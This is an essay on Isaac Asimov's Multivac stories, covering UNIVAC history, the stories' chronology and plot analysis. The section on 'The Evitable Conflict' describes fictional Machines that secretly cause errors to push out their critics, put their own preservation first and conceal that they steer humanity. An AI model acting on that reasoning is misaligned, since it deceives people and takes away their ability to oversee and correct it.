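# Multivac in Isaac Asimov's Stories, 1955 to 1983: A Portrait of a World-Managing Computer

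## Multivac's name, its model and the order of the stories

Multivac is a fictional computer, usually enormous and government-controlled, that appears in about sixteen short stories the American writer Isaac Asimov published between March 1955 and 1983. In most of them, Multivac answers questions that people ask in ordinary language. In several, it also runs some part of the world's affairs, from elections to crime prevention. Its size, age and powers change from story to story because Asimov reused the name when a plot needed a big computer and never wrote a history to connect the stories.

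Asimov (1920–1992) came to the United States from Russia as a small child, took a doctorate in chemistry in 1948 and taught biochemistry at Boston University's medical school. By the time he thought of Multivac, science-fiction readers knew him for two series: the robot stories, in which built-in laws stop robots from harming people, and the Foundation stories, about the fall of a galactic empire. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction (entry *Asimov, Isaac*) ranks him alongside Robert Heinlein as the most influential American science-fiction writer of his era. In 1958 he left teaching and most of his fiction writing for popular science. He blamed Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, for spoiling science fiction for him, though the encyclopedia suggests that a more personal crisis may have played a part. The dates of the Multivac stories reflect this break, as he wrote nine of the sixteen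 before the end of 1959 and the other seven over the next twenty-four years.

### What a computer was in 1955

Most people who bought a magazine in 1955 had never stood next to a computer. That March, the trade monthly Computers and Automation (1955) tried to count the general-purpose machines in use in December 1954, and its figures add up to 2,675. IBM accounted for 2,500, but only because the editors included models such as the Type 604, an electronic calculator that worked from punched cards. All other manufacturers together had installed 175. Large machines were much scarcer. Bochannek (2012), in *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*, puts the number of large-scale electronic computers in the country around 1952 in the single digits.

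The famous one was UNIVAC, the Universal Automatic Computer, made and sold by the office-machine company Remington Rand. It weighed more than eight tons. According to the public radio station KASU (2012), much of it sat in a cabinet big enough to walk into, with more than 5,000 vacuum tubes (the glass valves that switched current before transistors did) and tanks of mercury that stored data as sound waves. Rows of magnetic tape drives provided long-term storage. An operator typed instructions at a console, a large panel on top of a steel desk. Newspapers and broadcasters called such machines "Giant Brains", often with some mockery.

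So the corridors inside Multivac exaggerated a real feature of early computers. Berson (2011), in *Univac*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, recalled walking around inside the UNIVAC that Harvard received in 1956. In "Question", the first Multivac story, two technicians drink coffee in a recess inside the machine. Asimov gives it a billion tubes and a past that readers of a computer magazine would have recognised. At first Multivac could take in data only as patterns of punched holes, and it answered the same way. Later it could print words, and eventually speak them.

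A full-page advertisement for the Univac ran on the page before "Question" in that March 1955 issue. Remington Rand offered the machine for payrolls and stock control, whereas Multivac solves in minutes problems in economics and sociology that had defeated a generation of scientists.

### One tube or many

Asimov based the name on UNIVAC. He mistakenly read "Univac" as "uni" plus "vac", meaning one vacuum tube, and so called his far bigger machine "Multivac". The real UNIVAC had thousands of tubes.

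Asimov explained the coinage at least twice, and the two explanations don't quite match. In his autobiography *In Memory Yet Green* (1979), he says he got the idea that UNIVAC meant one vacuum tube into his head "without thinking", which makes it an honest mistake. But O'Toole (2011), in *Univac, Multivac (1955), Microvac (1956) and fictional etymologies*, quotes an earlier version from a 1973 book, where Asimov knows that UNIVAC is an acronym and writes that he "chose to consider it" one vacuum tube. In that version, Multivac is a deliberate pun. He also wrongly expands the acronym as "Universal Analog Computer". Berson objected to this in his reply to O'Toole, because UNIVAC was a digital computer. Digital computers work on separate digits, whereas analog computers represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages.

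"The Last Question", from November 1956, offers some evidence about which version to believe. A character in it half remembers that the "ac" in "Microvac", the name of one of Multivac's successors, stood for "analog computer". So by late 1956 Asimov knew that the ending was an abbreviation, but he already had the wrong word, "analog", which he repeated in print in 1973. The 1979 account could still be true, since he may have been mistaken when he coined "Multivac" and partly corrected himself later. The 1973 version probably presents his original mistake as a joke.

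### Election night, 1952

On 4 November 1952 the television network CBS used a UNIVAC to forecast the presidential election between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson as the votes came in. The machine was in Philadelphia, and in the New York studio the newsman Charles Collingwood sat at a mock-up of its console. According to IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' magazine, a statistical model drawn from past elections gave an expected vote for each city and county. As real returns arrived, the program measured how far they departed from the expected figures, then applied the same departure to places that had not yet reported. Pollsters had predicted a close race. Probably between nine and ten that evening, the calculation gave Eisenhower 438 electoral votes to Stevenson's 93, and the UNIVAC team hesitated to pass it on. Eisenhower won by 442 to 89. After midnight Art Draper of Remington Rand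 went on the air and, as Bochannek recounts, admitted that "It was right. We were wrong." The Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024) attributes the lasting fame of this account to a Remington Rand publicity campaign. Ira Chinoy, a journalism professor who spent two decades on the subject, told the University of Maryland that people repeat a "cartoon-like version" every four years. NBC also had a computer that night, the desk-sized Monrobot, and its forecast of an Eisenhower victory reached viewers before UNIVAC's did.

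After the broadcast, Americans were soon calling any computer a "UNIVAC", according to the Computer History Museum's *UNIVAC Predicts an Eisenhower Win!*, so a reader who met the word "Multivac" in 1955 needed no explanation. Asimov also took the plot of "Franchise" (August 1955) from the forecast. In the story, the computer needs only one voter to settle an election.

### One name, several machines

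Multivac's size varies from story to story. In "Question" it is half a mile long, a quarter of a mile thick and five storeys high. In "Franchise", published five months later, it is still half a mile long but only three storeys high. In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), it has grown for fifty years and fills Washington, D.C., out to the suburbs, with "tendrils" into every city and town on Earth. In *Creative Computing*'s reprint of "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1976), it is a "world-girdling" computer that commands millions of robots.

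The stories could describe one machine at different stages of its growth, and some readers take them that way. "The Last Question" encourages this reading, since its computers get more powerful from scene to scene over an immense stretch of time. Fans on Fandom's Asimov wiki have assembled a single chronology, in which production of Multivacs begins in the 1990s after a third world war.

Arranging the stories into a single chronology is fun but difficult. "Franchise" takes place in 2008, in a United States that still holds elections of a kind. "The Last Question" opens in 2061 and follows humanity out to the stars. Asimov set the 1975 story in a different future. In his introduction, which Creative Computing also printed, he asks readers to assume that today's world has ended in catastrophe and that a new one with very few people has replaced it. That catastrophe could be fitted between two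 scenes of "The Last Question", but the computer's character is harder to reconcile. In the 1956 story its successors outlast the human race, in the 1958 story it wants to die, and in the 1975 story it presides over the survivors. It makes more sense to give each story its own Multivac and to treat any likeness between them as a sign of what Asimov thought such a machine would be like.

### The stories in order

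Most of the dates below come from Main, in *The Fiction of Isaac Asimov*, a bibliography that the computer scientist Michael Main compiled.

| Story | First published | Where | The computer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Question" | March 1955 | *Computers and Automation* | stores all knowledge |
| "Franchise" | August 1955 | *If* | chooses the one voter |
| "The Dead Past" | April 1956 | *Astounding Science Fiction* | guides a time viewer |
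| "Someday" | August 1956 | *Infinity Science Fiction* | a toy tells stories |
| "The Last Question" | November 1956 | *Science Fiction Quarterly* | outlives humanity through successors |
| "Jokester" | December 1956 | *Infinity Science Fiction* | traces where jokes originate |
| "All the Troubles of the World" | April 1958 | *Super Science Fiction* | predicts crimes, wants death |
| "Anniversary" | March 1959 | *Amazing Science Fiction Stories* | answers a household's questions |
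| "The Machine That Won the War" | October 1961 | *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* | gets credit for victory |
| "My Son, the Physicist" | February 1962 | *Scientific American* (advertisement) | stays in the background |
| "Key Item" | July 1968 | *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* | stops answering questions |
| "The Life and Times of Multivac" | January 1975 | *The New York Times Magazine* | governs humanity's survivors |
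| "Point of View" | July 1975 | *Boys' Life* | gives inconsistent answers |
| "True Love" | February 1977 | *American Way* | searches for a bride |
| "It Is Coming" | 1979 | advertising brochure | helps contact an alien |
| "Potential" | 1983 | *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* | hunts for telepathic genes |

Bibliographers disagree about which stories belong on the Multivac list. One common version has fifteen titles and leaves out "The Dead Past", a story about a device for viewing history that mentions Multivac only in passing. In the line quoted on the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Isaac Asimov* page, an official complains that the queue for the viewer is long and the queue for Multivac, which guides its controls, is longer. Whether that makes it a Multivac story is a matter of taste. Tell Tale Books' *The Life and Times of Multivac* page lists only ten stories,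 omitting "Anniversary" and "True Love", while Fandom lists about twenty.

Some lists omit "Question" for another reason. After *Science World* reprinted it in April 1957, the writer Robert Sherman Townes noticed that it ended on the same dramatic line as his earlier story "Problem for Emmy". According to Asimov Reviews, Asimov found that he owned an anthology containing Townes's story. He gave his word that he had not consciously copied it and promised that "Question" would never appear in print again. He never included it in any of his collections, so readers who know Multivac only from his books have missed the computer's first appearance.

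Readers also often confuse the order of the three best-known stories. "The Last Question" came first, in the November 1956 issue of *Science Fiction Quarterly*. Asimov finished "All the Troubles of the World" in July 1957, and *Super Science Fiction* published it in April 1958. He completed "The Life and Times of Multivac" on 6 December 1974, and it appeared on 5 January 1975. The first volume of his collected stories (1990) may add to the confusion, because it prints the 1958 story before the 1956 one. Anyone who reads them in that order could conclude that Asimov began with doubts about his computer and got over them, although he wrote the triumphant story first.

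Publication dates can also mislead. Main dates the writing of "Key Item" to 1959, though its publication date suggests the late 1960s. The earlier date puts it close to "All the Troubles of the World" and well before the stories of the 1970s.

Asimov was not alone in imagining computers that governed. The issue of Computers and Automation that carried "Question" also had an article by Hans Schroeder of Milwaukee, "Computers to Make Administrative Decisions?". Schroeder wanted legislators to keep matters of emotion and opinion, such as declarations of war, and to let machines work out matters of fact, such as tax schedules, tariffs and farm price supports. He expected people to dislike the idea, and advised its supporters to stress the "benevolent" machine and to point out that men would always have to build it, instruct it and "feed" it.

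Multivac is Schroeder's benevolent machine on a much larger scale, and Asimov kept returning to it for twenty-eight years. To tell whether he kept believing in such a machine, one has to look at what Multivac does for people in each story, what it wants for itself, if anything, and how people treat it.

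## 1950 to 1956: from the Machines to the first Multivac stories

Five years before the first Multivac story, Asimov (1950) put computers in charge of the world economy in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. He called them the Machines. Most of the story is a fireside conversation between Stephen Byerley and Susan Calvin. Byerley is World Co-ordinator, the head of a government that covers the whole Earth. Calvin is almost seventy and has spent her career studying the behaviour of robots for the company that builds them. Byerley has noticed some small economic errors, and he fears that they are the first step towards a final war.

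### How the Machines run the economy

Byerley's world has four Regions, each with its own Machine. The Eastern Region, with its capital at Shanghai, holds 1.7 billion of Earth's 3.3 billion people. The Tropic Region covers most of Africa and South America, the Northern Region combines North America and the former Soviet Union, and the European Region has become an economic dependency of the Northern. Officials feed their Machine data on production, labour and demand, and it calculates where to put factories, how much they should make and how many workers each project can expect. Each Machine also depends on the other three, so a fault in one would spread to all of them.

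The Machines cannot force anyone to obey, but people follow their instructions because the results are good. Byerley says that unemployment, overproduction and famine have ended, and that it hardly matters any more who owns a factory, since any sensible owner would run it as the Machine advised. He also credits the Machines with ending war. In his account, Europe's wars over dynasty, religion and colonies each concerned a question that seemed impossible to settle without force. Force never settled these questions, which faded when society changed. Once atomic weapons existed, the ideological wars of the twentieth century could not continue until they faded too. Robots and space travel arrived in time to make that conflict irrelevant, and the Machines keep the new economy from starting another.

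The Machines have no bodies and hardly any personality, but they are robots, and people trust them because the First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm. People have no other way to check them. Vincent Silver, the robot company's research director, has explained why to Byerley. Mathematicians designed one artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and repeated the process for ten steps, until no human could follow the circuits. Byerley then gave a Machine the data behind one of its own mistakes and asked it to account for the discrepancy. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

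The mistakes are small. World Steel has overproduced by 20,000 long tons, which the world would use up in a few days. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have produced too little, and a plant at Tientsin that grows food without soil has laid off workers. But the errors are growing. In the East, waste has risen from about a thousandth of one per cent of output in the Machine's first years to nearly a tenth of one per cent.

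Byerley has toured the Regions, and each of his deputies has given him an excuse. Ching Hso-lin in Shanghai blames the complexity of growing some two thousand strains of yeast while public taste keeps changing. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropics, blames the canal's engineer, Francisco Villafranca, whose calculations ignored the effect of heavy rain and led to a cave-in. Villafranca swore that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time. Madame Szegeczowska in Geneva suspects that the Northern company in charge of Almaden never consulted the Machine.

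Hiram Mackenzie, in Ottawa, explains that nobody could be feeding the Machines false data because they reject any figure that conflicts with the rest of their data. A Machine told that the average July temperature in Iowa is 57 degrees Fahrenheit would give no answer. Mackenzie also warns Byerley that the Machine does not know everything. Expert cotton buyers grade a bale by feeling a tuft of it, but neither they nor the chemists can say exactly what the buyers are testing for, so nobody can give the Machine that data.

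### Calvin's reading of the errors

Byerley suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful men who resent taking orders from computers, are ignoring the Machines' instructions on purpose so that the economy will falter and the public will lose faith in the Machines. Vrasayana, who lost his iodine plant in the East to a more efficient competitor, belongs to the Society, as do Villafranca, five directors of World Steel and at least one man from the Almaden company. Byerley wants to outlaw the Society and make every applicant for an executive or technical post swear that he does not belong to it, even if this restricts civil liberties somewhat.

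Calvin tells him that it won't work. She argues that when an executive departs from his instructions, the departure becomes data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far and in which direction he tends to stray, and it biases its next answer so that his disobedience leads to the best result. So disobedience cannot explain the errors. Byerley has already ruled out faulty circuits and false data, and the only possibility left is that the Machines are making the errors deliberately.

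Calvin explains why they would by restating the First Law. Because the Machines work for everybody, their version must read, "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." She and Byerley agree that economic dislocation harms humanity most, and that its most likely cause would be the destruction of the Machines. The Machines must therefore protect themselves before anything else. For an ordinary robot, self-preservation comes last, after protecting people and obeying orders. Calvin reverses that order for the Machines without adding a new law.

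The Machines use small errors to weaken the few people who threaten them, and do no more damage than that requires. Vrasayana now has a lesser job at the competing plant, Villafranca has resigned, and the Almaden company is selling out to local owners. Calvin expects the steel directors to lose control of their industry. She says a Machine may harm an individual only minimally and only to save a greater number.

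Her theory explains some things that Byerley's does not. Vrasayana had not disobeyed anybody. The Machine let a rival open in his city and, to Ching's surprise, never warned him to modernise. Villafranca's complaint, which Ngoma laughs off, also makes sense if the Machine did give him a bad calculation and later denied it. But in that case the Machine caused a cave-in. Ngoma believes nobody died, though he isn't certain. Asimov leaves open whether the Machine could predict the collapse precisely enough to spare the workers or risked their lives.

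Calvin admits that she is guessing, based on a lifetime with robots. No inquiry could prove her wrong, because by her account the Machines would hide the truth. Deseret News (2026), retelling the plot, described the Machines as starting to "glitch". Byerley thinks so at the beginning of the evening, but Calvin tells him that nothing has gone wrong.

### What humanity loses

Calvin's best evidence is the Machine's refusal to explain the steel figures. Because it declined to give an explanation rather than claiming that none existed, she concludes that the explanation itself would do harm. People who learned that computers were steering their future might feel unhappy and humiliated, and she counts that as harm under the First Law. She has therefore widened the law twice, from one person to the whole species and from injury to wounded pride. The second change means that a machine built to protect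 people must also keep them from learning that it steers their future.

Byerley concludes that if Calvin is right, the Society for Humanity is right too, and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin agrees, but says, "It never had any, really," because climate, war and economic forces that nobody understood had always decided what happened to people. The Machines understand those forces and are obliged to use them for humanity's good. Calvin doesn't claim to know what that good is. It might be a farming world with fewer people, one enormous city, a rigid caste society or complete anarchy, and the Machines would move towards it quietly, because people would resist any change from what they were used to. Byerley calls this horrible, but Calvin answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!", because no conflict will ever again be inevitable.

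Calvin compares the Machines with the weather, which nobody controls either. Unlike a drought, though, the Machines study people and adjust to what they do next. People could misjudge the old forces and still resist them, vote about them or stumble into something better, but the Machines include resistance in their calculations. Calvin's case is strong on results, as there is no war or famine. It is much weaker on whether people have a say, and Asimov leaves Byerley without an answer as the fire goes out.

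### Two technicians inside Multivac

Multivac starts out with far less power than it has later. In "Question", published in Computers and Automation in March 1955, it solves the problems that people set for it. Joe Cialli, the older of the two technicians, insists that this is all it does. People choose the data and arrange the circuits, and then electrons follow the easiest path. Human brains wrote *Hamlet* and human brains built Multivac, so he sees the computer as just a very large lever. Ben LeLancey, who feels as if the machine were watching him eat, asks what a human brain does that is so different.

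They are arguing during an idle hour. When nobody has a question for Multivac, the technicians leave it "on its own", with a circuit that allows random electrical noise to combine items from its memory. Some of the combinations are useful enough that scientists hurry to follow them up. Joe says it is like giving a man time off to think quietly. Ben picks up on the word "think", and Joe backs down and calls it a metaphor.

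That day Multivac has been strangely silent. Then it remarks that George Washington was the father of his country but had no children. Joe finds this funny and easy to explain, since the computer had simply joined two seemingly conflicting statements with "but". Ben thinks it sounded surprised. Joe asks how anybody could ever tell that such a machine was alive, and Ben, who wants to end the conversation, suggests switching it back to ordinary work. As he reaches out, Multivac begins asking repeatedly who it is, and Joe gets to the lever and cuts it off.

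Asimov ends the story there, with Joe's theory still barely possible. Random noise might string together three common words, but it doesn't as easily explain why they keep repeating. The man who has been saying that there was nothing inside to worry about lunges for the switch, white-faced. Even so, the technicians are in complete control. They decide when Multivac may wander, and one of them can cut off its first question about itself by flipping a switch.

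Townes recognised this ending from his own 1952 story, and Asimov withdrew "Question" because of the resemblance. Asimov found Townes's story in an anthology, which he may have owned because it also included his robot story "Robbie". He insisted that "Question" and Townes's story were otherwise completely different, and in 1985 he described the episode, without naming Townes, in an editorial called "Plagiarism".

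### A vote, and a question about jokes

Multivac first takes part in government in "Franchise". The computer has nearly all the information it needs to work out who would win an election, but, as Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013) explains, it cannot measure certain social influences. So it picks one representative citizen and questions him about things like the price of eggs. In 2008 it picks Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana. According to Fandom, the law obliges him to accept, and he dreads being blamed for a bad result, but afterwards he is proud of having voted for everyone. The Forward's *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election* uses him as an example of a voter who finds the responsibility too heavy. Asimov also wrote a shorter version, which appeared in Computers and Automation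 in September 1955. The magazine's editor later had to print a note that the longer version had come out in *If* the month before. The shorter version has a dozen voters. Muller sits for three hours wired to instruments that record his pulse, sweat and brain waves, because the strength of his feelings matters more to Multivac's calculation than his opinions. His reward is a page of career advice, which gives him a 0.923 probability of staying reasonably happy if he keeps his job as a clerk. Officials keep the computer's location and methods secret and make him sign a promise never to reveal the questions, explaining that secrecy protects the people who service Multivac from outside pressure.

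By "Jokester", published in December 1956, Multivac has grown to ten miles in length and can solve any problem if somebody asks it a meaningful question. The difficulty is now finding such questions, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Besides reason, it takes the kind of intuition with which a chess grandmaster sees the best move among quadrillions, so the world depends on about twelve people called Grand Masters, of whom one or two appear in a generation. No official can discipline them or judge whether their questions are worth asking, and Abram Trask, who heads the government's Division of Computers and Automation, has to request a meeting with one as a favour.

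A Grand Master doesn't get an answer in plain words either. Most of Multivac's bulk is used to turn words into symbols, and a machine that could also turn every answer back into words would have to be at least four times as large. Analysts translate the answers with smaller computers. One of them, Timothy Whistler, compares Multivac to the priestess at Delphi, whose obscure sayings also needed interpreting.

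Whistler worries about a Grand Master named Noel Meyerhof, a lonely man who tells jokes to win company and has now started telling them to Multivac. Trask investigates and finds nothing he could forbid. Meyerhof has noticed that he has told hundreds of jokes but never made one up, and has never met anyone who did. He asks Multivac where jokes come from, and the answer that best fits the data is that extraterrestrials composed them. They plant them in human minds to study human psychology, much as people study rats in mazes.

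He has also asked what will happen to the human race when it learns the answer to his first question. Whistler works for another hour and reads out that the experiment is useless once a single person knows about it, so it has ended. The three men try to think of a joke and can't, and Trask declares that nobody will ever laugh again.

The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from only three frightened men in an office. But nobody in the room doubts it, and Asimov writes that in fifty years no one who doubted a Grand Master and Multivac together had been right.

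### Two stories at the edge of the series

"The Dead Past" and "Someday", also from 1956, add less to the portrait of Multivac. "The Dead Past" opened the April issue of Astounding Science Fiction (1956). In Main's summary, a history professor and a physics instructor find out that the government is suppressing research into a device for viewing the past. Multivac's only role is to guide the device's controls.

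"Someday" is about eleven-year-old Niccolo Mazetti, his friend, and his old storytelling machine, a toy-sized computer called a Bard. Asimov doesn't seem to have counted it as a Multivac story. In *The Complete Robot*, he put it under "Some Non-human Robots", but put "Point of View" and "True Love", both about Multivac, under "Some Immobile Robots".

### Machines that conceal, a computer that answers

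Much of the early Multivac already appears in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in the comfortable opinions of Mackenzie, whom Calvin proves wrong. He holds that the Machine is only a tool, and that society still needs people intelligent enough to think of the proper questions. In "Jokester" (1956), thinking of such questions is a profession. Mackenzie also cites cotton buyers, whose judgement nobody can convert into numbers. Norman Muller has a similar role in "Franchise" (1955), where Multivac consults him because it cannot calculate how irrational people are.

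People keep a command over Multivac that they have lost over the Machines. The Machines act without waiting for a request and treat anyone who tries to remove them as a problem to solve, whereas Multivac works when somebody gives it a question or flips a switch. It asks only one question unprompted, about itself, and Joe ends that with a lever. People do not understand Multivac much better than they understand the Machines, since they need analysts to read its answers and have to trust the Grand Masters. But the secrets in the Multivac stories are kept by people or governments, as in "Franchise", where the oath of silence comes from the technicians.

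Asimov doesn't mention a First Law for Multivac in "Question" or "Jokester", and its absence matters in "Jokester". The Machine that Byerley questions withholds its explanation because the truth would make people unhappy, whereas Multivac tells Meyerhof the truth about jokes, which ends laughter. A computer following Calvin's rule would have told him that the matter admitted of no explanation. Meyerhof also asked what the answer would do to humanity, but he asked both questions in the same sitting, and Whistler translated the dangerous answer first.

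## November 1956: the computer that outlasts humanity in "The Last Question"

*The Last Question*, published a month before "Jokester", follows Multivac and its successors over ten trillion years. Six times someone asks the computer of the day whether anything can stop the universe from running down, and each time it replies that it has too little data. The last computer finds the answer only after there is nobody left to tell.

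### A five-dollar bet

On 14 May 2061 the whole Earth stops using coal and uranium and begins to run on sunlight, beamed down from a station one mile across that circles at half the distance of the Moon. Multivac made this possible. It had spent decades designing ships and plotting their routes to the Moon, Mars and Venus, but Earth had never had enough fuel to send them farther. A week later two of Multivac's attendants, Alexander Adell and Bertram Lupov, escape the public celebrations with a bottle and hide in an underground chamber where part of the machine is visible.

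Adell and Lupov, like the technicians in "Question", have found Multivac idling. It now has miles of panels, and it adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do so quickly or well enough. The two men feed it data, put questions into a form it can use and translate its answers. They have a vague notion of the general plan of its circuits, and no one else knows more.

Adell says that people now have all the energy they could ever use, forever. Lupov points out that the sun will last only ten billion years. He says moving to another sun won't help, and compares it to sheltering from the rain under a tree and planning to step under the next one when the first is wet through. He estimates that giant stars burn out within a hundred million years, that dwarfs might last two hundred billion, and that everything will be dark in a trillion years. Adell wonders whether people could build things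 up again someday. Lupov bets him five dollars that it can't be done.

Adell, drunk enough to try but still able to phrase the question, asks Multivac whether mankind will one day be able to restore the sun to its youth after it has died, without any net expenditure of energy. The lights stop flashing and the relays go quiet. Then a teletype prints "Insufficient data for meaningful answer." Lupov calls off the bet, and by morning both men have hangovers and have forgotten the incident.

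### Why the ice melts

While they argue, Adell watches the ice cubes slide about in his drink, and melting ice is a good example of what he is asking about. Entropy measures how far energy has spread out and become unusable. When heat flows from a warmer thing to a colder one, the warmer one loses entropy equal to the heat divided by its temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero. The colder one gains entropy by the same rule. A 30-gram ice cube at 273 kelvins needs about 10,000 joules to melt. If the heat comes from a room at 293 kelvins, the room loses 10,000/293, or about 34.1 joules per kelvin, and the ice gains 10,000/273, or about 36.6. Total entropy rises by about 2.5 joules per kelvin.

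The difference in temperature between the ice and the room could have driven a very small engine, and now it can't, although no energy has disappeared. Because heat flows by itself only from warmer things to colder ones, the gain in entropy is always larger than the loss. A freezer can turn the water back into ice, but it uses electricity and warms the kitchen by more than it cools the water, so the total entropy rises again.

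People can therefore undo the damage in one place as long as they have fresh energy from somewhere else. Earth gets that energy from the sun, but the universe has no outside source. In the second scene, a little girl suggests putting in a new power unit, as her father does with her toy robot, and he tells her that the stars are the power units.

Physicists call the final state of the universe heat death. StarTalk (2016) gives a fuller account than Asimov's, in which the huge black holes at the centres of galaxies swallow what is left after the last stars run out of fuel, and then evaporate. Asimov's 1956 story has no black holes, though in 1989 he added them to a planetarium show based on it.

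Everything else the computer does for people involves finding energy, moving it or using it better, all of which physics allows. Reversing entropy would break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of a closed system does not fall. A physicist would have told Adell that it was impossible. "Insufficient data" is a strange reply to a seemingly settled question, and the plot depends on it because it implies that the answer could change with more knowledge.

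### The family ship and the Galactic Council

More than a thousand years later, Jerrodd, his wife Jerrodine and their daughters, Jerrodette I and Jerrodette II, are emigrating to the planet X-23. Their ship has its own computer, a Microvac, which looks like a thick metal rod running the length of the ship. It steers, calculates the jumps through hyperspace (a short cut outside ordinary space) and answers questions. Jerrodd is proud of it but knows almost nothing about it. In his father's youth each planet had only one computer, a Planetary AC that covered a hundred square miles. Then molecular valves replaced transistors, and a machine far more complicated than Multivac could fit in a family's ship.

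Jerrodd dimly remembers being told what the "ac" in the name stood for, but copies of the story differ on the wording. Cooperman's *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer* quotes the 1990 collected edition, which has "analog computer". The University of Oregon's online text has "automatic computer", which is what the letters meant in UNIVAC. Someone has probably corrected the word. Unless the 1956 magazine had "analog", the line can't show that Asimov was already making that mistake then.

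The girls start to cry when they hear that the stars will run down, so Jerrodd asks the Microvac how to turn them on again and tells it to print the reply. He reads the strip and announces that the Microvac will take care of everything when the time comes. After Jerrodine sends the girls to bed, Jerrodd rereads the strip, which has the same five words that Adell got, and destroys it.

The University of Liverpool's *Changing Natures*, an introduction to a set of stories, connects "The Last Question" with the interest that scientists and engineers of 1956 were taking in the international centralization of resources. That fits Multivac and the later computers, but not the Microvac, a personal computer that each family has at home. In the next scene, Asimov returns to a single central computer.

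The Galactic AC appears about 20,000 years after the bet, when two officials, VJ-23X and MQ-17J, are working on a report to the Galactic Council. They look about twenty, but one is 223 and the other not quite two hundred, because the Galactic AC has worked out how to prevent old age and death. MQ-17J carries a two-inch cube that connects him to the computer through hyperspace. He can describe the computer, a web of force-beams a thousand feet across on a small world of its own, which Jerrodd could not have done for his Microvac. But MQ-17J has never seen it and wonders whether he ever will.

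VJ-23X suggests, not seriously, that they ask the computer how to reverse entropy. When his colleague does, VJ-23X is startled and says everybody knows you can't turn smoke and ash back into a tree. A thin, beautiful voice from the cube answers that there is insufficient data for a meaningful answer, and the two men go back to their report.

### How fast the galaxies fill

The report is about overcrowding. Since nobody dies, the population doubles every ten years, and the Galaxy will be full in five years. MQ-17J calculates that people will then fill another galaxy in ten years, two more in the following ten, and four more in the ten after that. If the first galaxy is full at year zero, the number full after *t* years is 2^(*t*/10). His early figures match this formula, but his later ones are badly wrong.

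| Years after the Galaxy fills | Galaxies full, by MQ-17J's account | Galaxies full, doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | a thousand | 2^10 = 1,024 |
| 1,000 | a million | 2^100, about 10^30 |
| 10,000 | the entire known universe | 2^1,000, about 10^301 |

At this rate, filling a million galaxies takes two hundred years, not a thousand. VJ-23X puts the number of galaxies at a hundred billion or more, and doubling reaches a hundred billion in about 365 years. Asimov seems to have multiplied by a thousand at each step of the calculation instead of for each century.

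The mistake makes the officials' problem look much milder than it is. MQ-17J wants to frighten the Council, but he says the universe will be full in ten thousand years. The correct figure is less than four centuries, well within the lifetime of everybody in the room.

His argument about energy also needs more care. Mankind uses two "sunpower units" a year, and the Galaxy gives out a thousand. If energy use grew only as fast as the population, every new galaxy would add its own thousand units and people would still use a fifth of one per cent of the supply. His crisis depends on his further claim that energy use is growing faster than the population, and nobody in the scene asks why each person needs more every year.

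By the next scene the doubling has stopped. Few new people are coming into existence, and there is little room for them. Asimov doesn't explain who stopped the growth or how. Much later he gives the total as a trillion trillion trillion bodies, or 10^36. Spread over a hundred billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, that is a hundred trillion people per star.

### Minds without bodies

The fourth scene has no date, but the original sun is already a white dwarf, so by Lupov's figure some ten billion years have passed. People's immortal bodies lie dormant on their planets while their minds wander through space. One mind, Zee Prime, meets another, Dee Sub Wun, and becomes curious about the galaxy where people began. The Universal AC has receivers everywhere, so Zee Prime only has to call out to it.

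Nobody knows where the Universal AC is. One man once got near enough to sense a globe two feet across and hard to see, with the rest of the machine in hyperspace. Human beings no longer have any part in making it. Each Universal AC spends a million years or more gathering the data to design a better one, builds it and then merges its memory and individuality into it. The Machines of "The Evitable Conflict" outgrew human understanding in much the same way. Zee Prime knows all this and isn't bothered by it. (Asimov returned to a computer that changes its own design in 1975.)

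Zee Prime is upset, however, to learn that the sun is dead. The Universal AC adds that a new world was built in time for the bodies of the people there, but doesn't mention who built it. Zee Prime asks how to keep the stars from dying and gets the usual reply. Unhappily, he starts to collect hydrogen for a small star of his own.

In the fifth scene all the minds have merged into one, which Asimov calls Man. Almost every star is a white dwarf. Man could crash these together to make new stars, but each new star would take a thousand of them. The Cosmic AC exists entirely in hyperspace, in a substance that is neither matter nor energy, and questions about its size no longer mean anything to Man. This is the only scene in which anyone presses the computer on its answer. Man orders it to collect more data, and it replies that it has been doing so for a hundred billion years. When Man asks whether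 the problem might be insoluble, it says, "No problem is insoluble in all conceivable circumstances." This is an article of faith, which Asimov gives to the computer without an argument. The computer promises to keep working, and Man agrees to wait.

Over the story the reply itself changes slightly, and the change is easy to miss because the sentence sounds the same each time.

| When | Computer | Form | How people ask | Reply |
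|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2061 | Multivac | miles of machinery, partly underground | in coded symbols | "Insufficient data for meaningful answer" |
| over 1,000 years later | Microvac | a metal rod as long as the ship | aloud | the same five words |
| about AD 22,000 | Galactic AC | a web of force-beams, 1,000 feet across | through a two-inch cube | the same, as a full sentence |
| billions of years on | Universal AC | a two-foot globe, the rest in hyperspace | by thought | adds "as yet" |
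| over 100 billion years on | Cosmic AC | wholly in hyperspace | by thought | keeps "as yet" |
| ten trillion years on | AC | wholly in hyperspace | by thought, just before merging | keeps "as yet", then solves it |

The computer gives a flat reply to the last humans who ask in ordinary speech, but from the Universal AC onwards it allows that it may one day know the answer.

### What the computer manages

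Multivac's successors do more for people than any other computer in the series. They supply power, fly ships and abolish death, and towards the end the Cosmic AC directs how Man should ration the remaining energy. But these computers don't govern as the Machines of 1950 do. The officials in the third scene answer to a council of people and are free to alarm it with any forecast they choose. Nothing in the text suggests that the Galactic AC has steered them to their conclusion or has any plan for them.

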